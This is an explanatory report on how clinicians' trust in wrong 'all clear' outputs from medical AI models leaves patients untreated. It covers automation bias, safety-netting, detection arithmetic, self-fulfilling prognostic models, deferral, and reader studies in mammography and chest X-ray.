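# When clinicians trust a wrong AI model: patients who go without care, and the safeguards against it

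## How a wrong model output becomes missing care

Hospitals and screening programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) models to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of disease and rank waiting cases by urgency. The output may be a score, a mark on an image, an alert, or the absence of an alert, and in most settings a clinician then decides what to do. When the model or the clinician clears a patient who has the disease, the result is a false negative. Clinicians and regulators worry that a clinician will believe a model's false negative and send a patient home without a further test or treatment that the patient would otherwise have had.

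In an invented example, a 61-year-old retired bus driver who smoked until his fifties sees his general practitioner (GP) about a cough that has lasted five weeks. He mentions that his trousers have become loose. The practice's software has already used his medical record to rate his lung-cancer risk as low. Nobody at the practice has weighed him for two years, so the record used for the score doesn't include his weight loss. The GP had intended to weigh him, feel for swollen glands above the collarbone and request a chest X-ray. With the low score on her screen and a full waiting room, she instead listens to his chest, hears nothing unusual and attributes the cough to a virus. She doesn't request an X-ray or refer him. Eight months later he coughs up blood, and a scan in the emergency department shows a tumour that has spread beyond the lung.

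The GP had one fact that the model lacked, the loose trousers, and she let the score outweigh it. That mistake is hard to see from the outside, because the score was low, the chest sounded normal and most coughs are harmless.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI support affects doctors' reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. A normal result can also cause false reassurance, in which the clinician cuts the search short and becomes less suspicious of disease.

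Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which reports work with pathologists, uses this division. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, and an omission error is failing to act because the system did not prompt action. The GP's failure to refer the bus driver could be either kind, depending on the software, though the harm to the driver is the same. If the screen showed "low risk, no referral needed" and the GP complied, she made a commission error, even though she took no action. If the software displays a message only for high-risk patients and the screen stayed blank, she made an omission error.

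Clinicians can follow a model when it is wrong (overreliance) or ignore it when it is right (underreliance). *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes two hospital scenes. In one, after weeks of false alerts, a nurse reflexively dismisses alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the other, a novice delays reporting a patient's decline because "the system did not flag anything". Both errors can leave a patient untreated, and correcting one can worsen the other. If a hospital lowers a model's alert threshold to miss fewer patients, it will also get more false alerts, and staff who see many false alerts learn to dismiss the true ones.

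### Adviser, sorter, rule-out

Where a person could still catch the error depends on the job that the model does.

The software gave the driver's GP an estimate, and she made the decision. This is the usual form of what developers call a human in the loop, where a person must review or approve a model's output before it takes effect. In theory, the GP has a good chance of catching an error during the consultation because the patient is in the room. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research and quality, calls the clinician in this position the "final filter" and warns that people do not always review AI output well or consistently, especially when they are short of time. It adds that hospitals often bring in these tools to lighten clinicians' mental load, and that clinicians may get that relief by checking less carefully.

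Suppose that the GP had requested the X-ray, and that the hospital used software to sort the radiologist's queue. Under the US rule for such software, which FindLaw reprints, the device alerts clinicians to urgent images but does not remove any case from the queue, and standard care remains the default for every patient. So the driver's film, wrongly left without a flag, keeps its ordinary place and a radiologist reads it some days later. That radiologist can catch the error, provided that the missing flag does not lead them to read the film less carefully. Even if they do catch it, the delay alone can harm a patient who needs care within hours. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes one hospital deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. A patient whose bleed the software misses does not benefit, and may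 wait longer than before if flagged cases move ahead.

In the rule-out role, a patient whose result the model reports as normal gets no further assessment. Vara, a Berlin company, announced in September 2026 that it had obtained European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without any radiologist reading it. If the software misses a woman's cancer, she receives a letter saying her result is normal, and no clinician checks the mammogram first. People can intervene earlier, when they set the threshold for "clearly normal", or later, when she finds a lump or comes to her next screening round. Vara also runs a monitoring system that returns a whole site to radiologist reading if the site's performance signals leave defined limits. This may catch a model that has begun to fail across a clinic, but it is much less likely to catch a single tumour missed while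 the model is otherwise performing normally.

The word "triage" can mislead here. Vara calls this use "autonomous triage", but under the US rule, triage software may never take a case away from the reader. Anyone who hears that a hospital "uses AI for triage" should ask whether a person still looks at the cases the software did not pick out.

It is hard to establish how many patients encounter any of these models. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 US marketing authorisations up to June 2026, with 335 in 2025 alone and 76% of the total in radiology. These are permissions to sell, and Alshahrani notes that they do not measure use. About a quarter of them cover scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI, which clinicians may not notice. The companies' own figures suggest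 wide use. Aidoc (2026), which sells radiology software, claims to be in nearly 2,000 hospitals, and Vara claims that its software is used in more than half of Germany's organised breast screening. Vara's figure covers all of its software, though, and any rollout of the rule-out function depends on national guidelines. However, *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, an August 2026 guide for practising radiologists, describes clinical adoption as still limited.

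### Why a wrong "clear" stays hidden

If the bus driver had been healthy and the software had called him high-risk, the GP would have sent him for a scan, which would have shown clean lungs. He would have had a bad fortnight and a dose of radiation, but everyone would have known that the alert was false. The test that follows a wrong alert exposes the error, but a wrong "clear" usually leads to no further test, so the error goes unnoticed until the disease becomes apparent.

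This also distorts what clinicians learn about a model from using it. Sánchez recounts an earlier external check of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning score that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before any independent evaluation. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Staff saw the false alerts as they came in, but the misses, arguably the worse fault, became visible only when they were counted across the whole population.

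Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call the clinician's side of this AI Omission Trust, which means treating a missing alert or a low score as positive evidence that the patient is safe, regardless of how often the model misses. They use "automation bias" only for recommendations that a clinician actively receives, whereas the usage above also includes omission errors. Their example is a radiology department whose model finds 95% of lung nodules. When the model flags a film, a protocol requires the radiologist to record an independent assessment before seeing the model's finding. If the model misses a nodule, the protocol never starts, the radiologist looks less closely, and the department later records the miss as a human oversight, with no mention of AI.

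That is a thought experiment, and Karraz and Shahin say that nobody has yet validated the construct. Part of it also seems too strong. They argue that making clinicians commit to a judgement first cannot protect against negative outputs, because there is no moment to intervene when the model stays silent. In their example, this follows from how the department wrote its protocol. A radiologist who is asked for a judgement only on flagged films can infer, when not asked, that the model found nothing. This would not happen if the protocol covered every film, because the radiologist would commit to a view before learning the model's output. The argument works better for a ward alarm, since staff might not reassess a patient until it sounds. Their claim that the harm leaves no trace of the AI is also too broad, since a hospital can log a low score even if it has nothing to log when an alarm stays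 quiet.

### Sensitivity, specificity and negative predictive value

Three figures help assess a model's "clear" results, each calculated for a different group of patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model calls clear. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of patients called clear who do not have the disease.

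NPV depends heavily on how common the disease is. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that the share of chest X-rays with abnormalities ranges from 1% to 20%. For both of those rates, the table compares a hypothetical model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to a clinic that has no model and calls every patient clear.

| Per 10,000 patients | Model, 1% ill | Model, 20% ill | Everyone called clear, 1% ill |
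|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Of these, called clear (false negatives) | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| Patients without the disease | 9,900 | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Of these, called clear | 8,910 | 7,200 | 9,900 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| NPV | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.0% |

The last column matters when a vendor quotes an NPV, because a model that calls every patient clear finds no disease and can still have an NPV of 99%. In breast screening, *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* puts the share of cancer-free examinations above 99%, so a model could reach an NPV of 99% there without detecting any cancer.

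A model with a high NPV can also miss a substantial share of the patients who are ill. In the first column, about one in 900 patients with a negative result has the disease, but the model misses one in ten of those who have it. Real devices can have error rates close to these invented ones. Sánchez cites an earlier trial, in 900 people, of an autonomous screening system for diabetic eye disease. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, so roughly one in eight patients with the disease got a negative result.

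### Three kinds of safety net

These figures describe the model alone. It misses ten of every hundred ill patients, and how many of those ten go without care depends on the safety net, meaning any second check meant to catch a miss.

The most familiar net is a person checking the model. Its strength depends on the person looking independently. Say that a clinician working unaided misses 20 of every 100 ill patients, and that the model misses 10. If the two sets of misses are unrelated and a flag from either one leads to a test, only about 2 patients slip past both. If the clinician simply accepts every "clear", all 10 do, and the second check has added nothing. (Two is optimistic even for a diligent clinician, because a faint tumour tends to be faint for everybody.)

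A model can also check a person's reading. Grand Challenge, an online register of radiology products, lists such a function for Vara's software, based on the company's own information. After a reader has called a mammogram normal or benign, the software looks for a cancer that the reader may have missed, and it alerts the reader only when its confidence is very high. This can protect patients from human error, but the software will not flag a tumour that it scores as normal.

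The remaining kind of net is a route back into care, which can work even if the clinician and the model were both wrong. General practice has long had one. Most GP consultations end without a definite diagnosis, and doctors often use the "test of time", waiting to see whether symptoms fade or develop. According to *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, Roger Neighbour coined the term "safety-netting" in 1987 for the habit that makes this waiting tolerable. The GP asks what should happen if the diagnosis is right, what would show that it is wrong, and what to do in that case.

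Safety-netting advice tells patients which changes, or which lack of improvement, should bring them back. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care*, which describes a way to code this advice from recorded consultations, distinguishes it from follow-up by its conditional form, "if x happens then do y". The bus driver might have been told to come back for an X-ray if his cough had not gone in three weeks, he lost more weight or he saw any blood. He might then have returned within the month. The advice relies on the patient to remember it, notice the change and get an appointment, and it offers little to a woman whose missed breast cancer has no symptoms yet.

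Doctors also give safety-netting advice unevenly. *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care*, an analysis of 77 filmed consultations, found safety-netting advice in 26, limited advice in 33 and none in 18. Patients got the advice in 10 of the 14 consultations where the doctor prescribed an antibiotic, including delayed prescriptions, but in only 16 of the other 63. Most clinicians who tell patients to return mention worsening symptoms but not that the working diagnosis could be wrong, according to *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*.

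A model's low-risk result could make this worse. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* notes that clinicians broadly agree that an uncertain diagnosis is a reason to give safety-netting advice. A GP who has just seen a low-risk result feels less uncertain, and may skip the advice as well as the X-ray.

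## What theory predicts about a clinician who checks a model

A GP who looks less carefully after a low score will miss some patients she would otherwise have found, but the software will also point her to patients she would have missed. Which effect is larger depends on a few rates and can be worked out by hand.

### How many ill patients the pair detects

Consider only patients who have the disease. The model flags a share Se of them (its sensitivity) and calls the others clear. When the model flags an ill patient, the clinician agrees with probability c. When the model calls an ill patient clear, the clinician catches the disease anyway with probability s. An ill patient can reach treatment by either route, so the clinician and the model together detect a share D:

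D = Se × c + (1 − Se) × s

Suppose a clinician working alone finds 80% of ill patients. Her hospital then gives her a model with a sensitivity of 90%, and she accepts 95% of its correct alerts. The table compares the results for 1,000 ill patients if she still catches 60% of the model's misses and if she catches only 10%.

| Of 1,000 ill patients | Clinician alone | With model, s = 0.60 | With model, s = 0.10 |
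|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags, clinician accepts | – | 855 | 855 |
| Model flags, clinician dismisses | – | 45 | 45 |
| Model misses, clinician catches | – | 60 | 10 |
| Both miss | – | 40 | 90 |
| Total detected | 800 | 915 | 865 |
| Total missed | 200 | 85 | 135 |

The clinician finds more patients with the model in both cases, but the totals can hide patients she misses because of it. Suppose she would also have caught 60% of these same 100 patients with no model. (This is below her usual 80% because the patients a model misses tend to be hard cases.) Alone, then, she finds 60 of the 100 and 740 of the other 900. The alerts raise the 740 to 855, a gain of 115. If s falls to 0.10, she also misses 50 patients she would have caught alone, and a hospital that counts only totals sees a net gain of 65.

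The formula does not imply that the loss of 50 is necessary for the gain of 115, because the gain comes from the alerts and the loss comes from what the clinician does when there is no alert. A defender of the model could answer that the time she saves on "clear" patients allows her to act on the alerts. That may be true in a busy clinic, but it would need evidence.

The totals are also a poor guide to s because, with this model, raising c by one percentage point detects nine more patients per 1,000, while raising s by one point detects only one more. If a hospital pressed its staff to accept every alert, c could rise to 1.00 and s could fall to 0.10, and the hospital would still detect 910 patients, almost as many as the 915 in the better column.

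A weak enough model makes the pair worse than the clinician alone. Setting D equal to her unaided detection rate, h, gives the sensitivity at which the two are level:

Se = (h − s) / (c − s)

With h = 0.80 and c = 0.95, this comes to about 57% if s = 0.60 and about 82% if s = 0.10. So a clinician who has nearly stopped checking needs a model slightly better than herself just to do as well as she did without it. The sepsis score described earlier, which missed two-thirds of cases, would fall far short of both figures.

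These results assume that c and s are fixed, which is convenient but unrealistic. A model with 57% sensitivity misses 430 of the 1,000 patients. Many of those are easy cases, and an attentive clinician would surely catch more than 60% of them, so the 57% figure is probably too high. The formula also leaves out healthy patients, so it doesn't count the false alarms that a model adds or prevents. The larger problem is that s depends on how the clinician responds to the model.

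### Why the two checks are not independent

Calculations about human and machine teams often assume conditional independence. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) defines this to mean that, once the patient's true condition is known, neither the person's judgement nor the algorithm's output helps predict the other. The paper describes this as an idealised setting in which neither has access to the other's output, and acknowledges that it may not hold in many real deployments. If it did hold, the clinician would catch 80% of the ill patients the model misses, the same share she catches of all ill patients.

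Shared difficulty lowers s, here from 0.80 to 0.60, even if the clinician never sees the model's output. Seeing the output lowers s further, and some of that further fall is rational. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) models this using signal detection theory, which treats a diagnosis as a judgement about whether the evidence is strong enough to cross a threshold. A person who knows the machine's error rates uses Bayes' law to update the probability that something is wrong, then sets a stricter threshold after a "clear" than after an alert.

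The strength of a clinician's findings can be measured by how many times more common they are in ill patients than in well ones. If a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a negative result divides the odds of disease by nine, so the clinician should act only on findings nine times as strong as she would need without the model. After an alert, findings one-ninth as strong are enough.

The effect on s is large. Suppose that a clinician working alone detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly suspects 10% of well ones. Suppose also that her evidence is independent of the model's, and that its strength is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. If she shifts her thresholds exactly as the theory recommends, c rises to about 0.97 and s falls to about 0.42. Overall, she does better, detecting 91.5% of ill patients and wrongly suspecting only 5% of well ones. But she misses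 58% of the ill patients the model missed, whereas alone she would have missed 20% of them.

A fall in s does not prove that a clinician has been careless. When s falls, even a clinician who uses the model perfectly will fail some patients whom she would have helped without it. False reassurance becomes a mistake when she relaxes more than the model's accuracy justifies, or when she relies on the model's average error rate for a patient for whom it is less accurate than average.

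The theory also assumes that the clinician gathers the same evidence as before and only judges it differently. But the bus driver's GP never weighed him or felt his neck, so she lacked the finding that might have crossed even the stricter threshold. A clinician can recognise a model's error only if she keeps gathering evidence. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* uses the term "broken leg" for cases in which human judgement correctly identifies an algorithm's error, and describes them as relatively uncommon.

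### Rare errors and repeated use

A clinician has little reason to keep checking a model's negative results if she almost never finds an error. In the earlier example, where 1% of the clinic's patients were ill, about one negative result in 900 was wrong. A clinician who sees 20 negative results a day will meet a wrong one roughly every 45 working days, and may not learn of it for months. If the model's sensitivity improves to 99%, the interval grows to about two working years. On every other day, the extra check takes time and only confirms the model's results.

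Karraz and Shahin make a similar argument about language models that occasionally invent facts. They reason that when most outputs are sound, clinicians see too few invented facts to learn how to spot them and gradually become less sceptical. They also list high past accuracy and time pressure among the conditions in which automation bias is strongest. This reasoning should apply equally to a missed tumour, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to language models.

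If vigilance does fall as models improve, a better model can leave more patients undetected. For example, if the model in the table missed 60 patients instead of 100, the clinician might come to trust it so much that her s fell from 0.60 to 0.10. She would then dismiss 47 correct alerts and overlook 54 of the 60 misses, so 101 patients would go undetected, up from 85. Trust would presumably also make her dismiss fewer correct alerts, and a rise in c from 95% to about 97% would cancel the increase. Theory alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

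Behaviour also changes with time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They separate the immediate effect, when a person first sees the algorithm's output, from the habituation effect, which is the further change after repeated use. The two add up to the global effect of having the algorithm throughout.

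If the clinician in the table starts at s = 0.60 and drifts to 0.10, the immediate effect is 115 more patients detected, the habituation effect is 50 fewer, and the global effect is 65 more. A trial in which she uses the model for one afternoon would measure an effect close to 115 more patients detected.

Wang and Baiocchi also criticise trials that show the output on a random selection of each clinician's cases. The clinician judges the remaining cases after weeks of working with the algorithm, so those cases no longer represent unaided practice. Wang and Baiocchi define a skilling effect as the difference between someone who has lost access to the algorithm and someone who never had it. This effect can also change the break-even sensitivity. If long use of the model reduces the clinician's unaided rate from 80% to 70%, the sensitivity that the model needs when s = 0.10 falls from 82% to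 71%, only because the clinician has become worse.

### Silence read as "all clear"

Karraz and Shahin begin their account of AI Omission Trust with the same signal detection theory. The more a clinician trusts a model to flag problems, the more she infers when it flags nothing, so the danger grows with the model's reputation. They add from psychology that people under time pressure want a reason to stop searching, and a negative output gives them one.

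Karraz and Shahin argue that when a model fails to flag a problem, the resulting harm leaves no trace of the AI. A dismissed alert stays in the log, and investigators can find a wrong recommendation that a doctor followed, but a missing alert leaves no comparable record. They conclude that existing estimates of harm from clinical AI cover only its positive outputs. If that is even partly right, a low number of AI-related incidents is weak evidence that a model's "clear" results are safe.

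The paper is a conceptual proposal based on 52 publications and has no original data. An earlier objection to it was that commit-first designs, in which the clinician records a judgement before seeing the model's output, can still help if the hospital requires a judgement on every case. The detection formula gives the size of that benefit.

Of the 100 patients whom the model misses, a clinician who must write down her opinion first will record a suspicion in 60, as she would alone. She then sees the model's output, "clear". If she stands by every suspicion, the pair misses 85 patients in total. If she abandons half her suspicions, s is 0.30 and the pair misses 115, which is still better than 135. The design fails only if she drops nearly all of them. Even then, the file contains her original opinion and the model's output, so investigators could see what happened.

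Their own recommendations also make sense only if clinicians can check a model's negative output. For high-risk settings, they want the interface to prompt the clinician to verify independently even when the output is negative. After any missed diagnosis, they want investigators to ask whether a model was running, what it produced and whether anyone checked.

A ward alarm is harder to cover because no case opens on a screen until the alarm sounds. The hospital would have to choose when to ask for an opinion, for instance by asking the nurse at each round of observations.

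The extra work is a more serious objection than the one Karraz and Shahin raise. In the clinic where 1% of patients are ill, raising s from 0.10 to 0.60 would save five patients in every 10,000, but the clinician would have to record 10,000 judgements. Clinicians who find this burdensome may start to write "normal" by reflex, and the commitment would then protect nobody.

### Predictions that make themselves true

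In the examples so far, the model's prediction had no effect on whether the patient had the disease. But a forecast of how a patient will fare can affect the outcome, because it can change the treatment.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital offers radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and it correctly associates fast growth with early death. However, fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit and continues it for those who don't.

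The following invented numbers for 200 patients illustrate the result. The model predicts that everyone with a slow-growing tumour will survive and everyone else will die.

| | Before: hospital treats everyone | After: hospital treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, of 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Alive at six months, of 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
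| Correct predictions, of 200 | 120 | 140 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen survivor as more likely to survive than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than guessing. For a yes-or-no prediction, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in the 2023 preprint of their paper. After the change in policy, the model predicted survival for 60 of the 80 survivors (75%) and death for 80 of the 120 patients who died (67%), so its AUC was 0.71.

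Of every 100 patients the model predicted would die, 80 now die, up from 60. These 20 additional deaths make the model look better, including to clinicians at the bedside, who learn from experience to trust it.

No one can pick out the 20 from the records, because the other 60 would have died even with radiotherapy. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. It argues that both kinds make learning harder, because clinicians who act on a prediction never find out what would have happened otherwise.

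The pattern in this example also holds for other numbers. Suppose that a hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the treatment never does harm, the AUC cannot fall, and the policy is harmful whenever the excluded group would have benefited. In their simulations, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effect. Their proof covers only one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating either everyone or no one, and they leave more complex cases to later work.

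An auditor who finds poor calibration after a model is deployed, meaning that predicted and observed rates don't match, could be seeing either harm or success. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, and only 20% now survive. But a model that improves care also loses its calibration, because patients who receive better treatment do better than predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is calibrated both before and after it guides treatment has made no difference to outcomes.

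Retraining the model can make matters worse. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the doctors withhold ECMO and he dies. The hospital later retrains the model on records full of such deaths, and its estimate for similar patients drops to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but nobody will find out because these patients no longer receive it.

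A wrong "low risk" prediction has the opposite effect. Suppose 200 heart patients all take a preventive drug, and 40 of the 100 rated high risk and 10 of the 100 rated low risk have heart attacks. If the hospital stops the drug for the low-risk group, and 20 of them then have heart attacks, the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.62, so routine monitoring might detect the problem.

It has that chance because heart attacks bring people to hospital. An early cancer that nobody looks for doesn't bring the patient in, so the monitoring of a diagnostic model can fail. Suppose the hospital in the first table learns only of the patients its clinicians diagnose, and calculates the model's sensitivity from them. With s = 0.60, the model flagged 855 of 915 known cases, an apparent sensitivity of 93%. With s = 0.10, it flagged 855 of 865, or 99%. The true sensitivity is 90% in both cases. The model therefore appears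 better when clinicians check less, at least until the missed patients come back with symptoms.

van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best remedy to be a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares how their patients fare. Balcarcel and colleagues agree in principle but point out that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Another option is a model that estimates the outcome under each treatment. In the radiotherapy example it would have predicted 40% survival with treatment and 20% without for fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for slow ones, which makes the right choice obvious. Building one requires trial data or strong assumptions about why past patients received what they did. For models that learn from their own decisions, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight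 to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, at the price of having less data to learn from.

### Hiding the doubtful outputs

If clinicians follow wrong outputs, a designer can try not to show them. This is selective prediction, also called deferral. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, trace it to work on classifiers with a "reject" option from 1970. For each prediction the system also computes a reliability score between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the rule is:

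Show the prediction if its estimated reliability exceeds a threshold t. Otherwise hide it and ask the clinician to decide.

The reliability score can draw on the model's uncertainty or its record with similar patients. Jabbour and colleagues say the score needs to track how likely the prediction is to harm the clinician's decision.

A fixed threshold does not account for who takes over the case, so "learning to defer" methods try to learn when the system should hand a case to the person. In principle, the best rule depends on the clinician's errors as well as the model's. It may be worth showing an unreliable prediction if clinicians do even worse on such patients, or hiding a fairly reliable one if they do better.

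Deferral could help the clinician who catches only 10% of the misses when she sees the output. Suppose the system hides 70 of the 100 wrong "clears" and, because no reliability score is perfect, 100 of the 900 correct alerts. She judges the hidden cases as she would alone, catching 60% of the 70 and about 82% of the 100. Including the cases where she still sees the output, she detects 887 patients instead of 865.

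In the remaining 30 wrong "clears", the model was confident. The bus driver could easily have been one of them. His record contained no sign of weight loss, so a reliability score computed from the same record would not have flagged his result as doubtful.

The gain of 22 patients assumes that a clinician who learns that the model has withheld its opinion decides as she would alone. Researchers who simulate deferral typically make the same assumption. They collect the clinician's and the model's decisions separately and then combine them, using her unaided answer wherever the model abstains. If her detection rate on those cases fell by about 13 percentage points, the gain would disappear.

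There are reasons to expect clinicians to be somewhat less accurate when a model abstains than when they have no model. A clinician used to prominent warnings may take an abstention notice as a sign that the model found nothing alarming. The risk seems greater when the model assesses several diseases at once. A doctor with a breathless patient might see "pneumonia: likely", find the heart-failure prediction hidden, and settle on pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues tested 259 clinicians, who missed more diagnoses when the model abstained than when they had no model.

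## Experiments in which the model is made to be wrong

So far this report has used an invented number for s, the probability that a clinician catches an ill patient whom the model has marked as clear. Researchers can measure s by showing clinicians cases on which a model is wrong, but these are scarce in ordinary practice. In the earlier clinic, where 1% of patients were ill and the model found 90% of them, a researcher would need 20,000 patients to collect 20 misses. So researchers usually run a reader study, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of past or invented cases under different conditions, and make sure the model is wrong on many of them.

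Some researchers run a real model on archived cases and select the ones it gets wrong. Others make up the output, tell participants that it comes from an AI model, and choose which cases it will get wrong. A real model tends to miss hard cases, and participants may do badly on those whatever the model's output. With made-up output, the researcher can label a scan with an obvious tumour as clear, an error that a good real model would seldom make.

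The choice of comparison matters even more. Suppose readers get 60% of cases right on their own, 80% when the model's advice is correct and 20% when it is wrong. Wrong advice lowers accuracy by 40 points compared with no advice and by 60 points compared with correct advice, but 20 of those 60 points are help that the readers would not have had without a model.

### Mammograms and chest X-rays, 2004 to 2024

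Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, found the effect more or less by accident. They wanted to know how often readers fail when computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, fails. In an earlier British trial, the software had missed only about 16 of 60 cancers, which gave them too few examples. So they assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read these cases with the software's marks. The researchers kept the new set as similar as they could to the earlier ones so that the readers wouldn't notice how much worse the software performed on it.

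Readers using the software found only 52% of the cancers. That was so low that the researchers couldn't tell whether the software had misled the readers or the films were too hard, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without it. For cancers that the software missed, 46% of readings were right without the software and 21% with it (quoted in Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*).

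Both explanations were therefore partly true, since the films were hard to read and the software made them harder. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the second group may have been more skilled. But more skilled readers should have done better on all the cancers, and the gap was widest on those the software had failed to mark correctly. The software also marked about three-quarters of the healthy cases in this set. Readers used to seeing marks on most films may have taken a film without marks as an unusually strong sign that the patient was healthy.

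In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a sham AI system that suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were correct on the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong on 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

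These are probably the most alarming numbers in this literature, but the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with unaided reading, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 60-point gap was harm from wrong AI advice. The study also counted a rating as wrong whether it was too high or too low, so it mixes errors that could leave a cancer untreated with errors that would send a healthy woman for more tests.

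Bernstein and colleagues had radiologists judge the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the films showed lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each film "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter read the label aloud. The sham AI labelled four of the films with cancer normal, eight of those without cancer abnormal, and the other 78 correctly. The researchers also varied whether they told the radiologists that the AI's results would be kept on record, and whether a box marked the suspicious region on films labelled abnormal.

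| Condition | Missed, on the 4 cancers the AI called normal | False alarms, on the 8 healthy films the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on record, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on record, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The difficulty of the films does not easily explain the first column. The same radiologists had acted on nearly all of these cancers when they read alone, but dismissed between a fifth and a third of the readings once the AI disagreed. Wrong advice can therefore lead radiologists to dismiss cancers that they would usually act on.

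The differences between the three AI conditions are much less certain. The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists, who had guessed that they were studying his or her behaviour. The remaining five readers and four films give only 20 readings in each row, so the apparent benefit of the box amounts to two or three readings. (The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, which is why they are not multiples of five.) The session with boxes also always came last, after the readers had seen each film three times.

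It's also odd that boxes reduced misses, since none appeared on the four cancers in question. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films saved the readers effort, leaving more for films without one. But readers could just as easily learn to assume that a film without a box needs no further attention. Deleting the AI's result from the record clearly reduced only false alarms. The difference in misses, 33.0% against 26.7%, could easily be chance. The researchers attribute the effect of deletion to readers feeling that it's legally riskier to disagree with an AI when the record will show it.

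### A real model with no planted errors

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used commercial AI software without altering its output. The study included 758 screening mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half from women who received a breast cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists read them as a Swedish screening unit would, with two readers for each case and a discussion of any case that either had flagged. Six weeks later, they read the mammograms again with the software's scores and marks on the screen.

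With AI, the readers missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, so the number they detected fell from 307 to 284 out of 379 (sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%). They also recalled fewer healthy women, 53 instead of 124 (specificity rose from 67% to 86%). Double reading did not prevent the drop in sensitivity, presumably because both readers saw the same AI output.

The radiologists' unaided performance in this study was far from normal, so the results don't show that the software made screening worse. When the same mammograms went through ordinary screening between 2010 and 2013, readers found 232 of the cancers and recalled only 6 of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually sensed how common cancer was in the set and became more suspicious without meaning to. The software's threshold came from ordinary screening,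 and using it brought their readings partly back toward normal. Even with AI, they found 52 more cancers than the original readers had.

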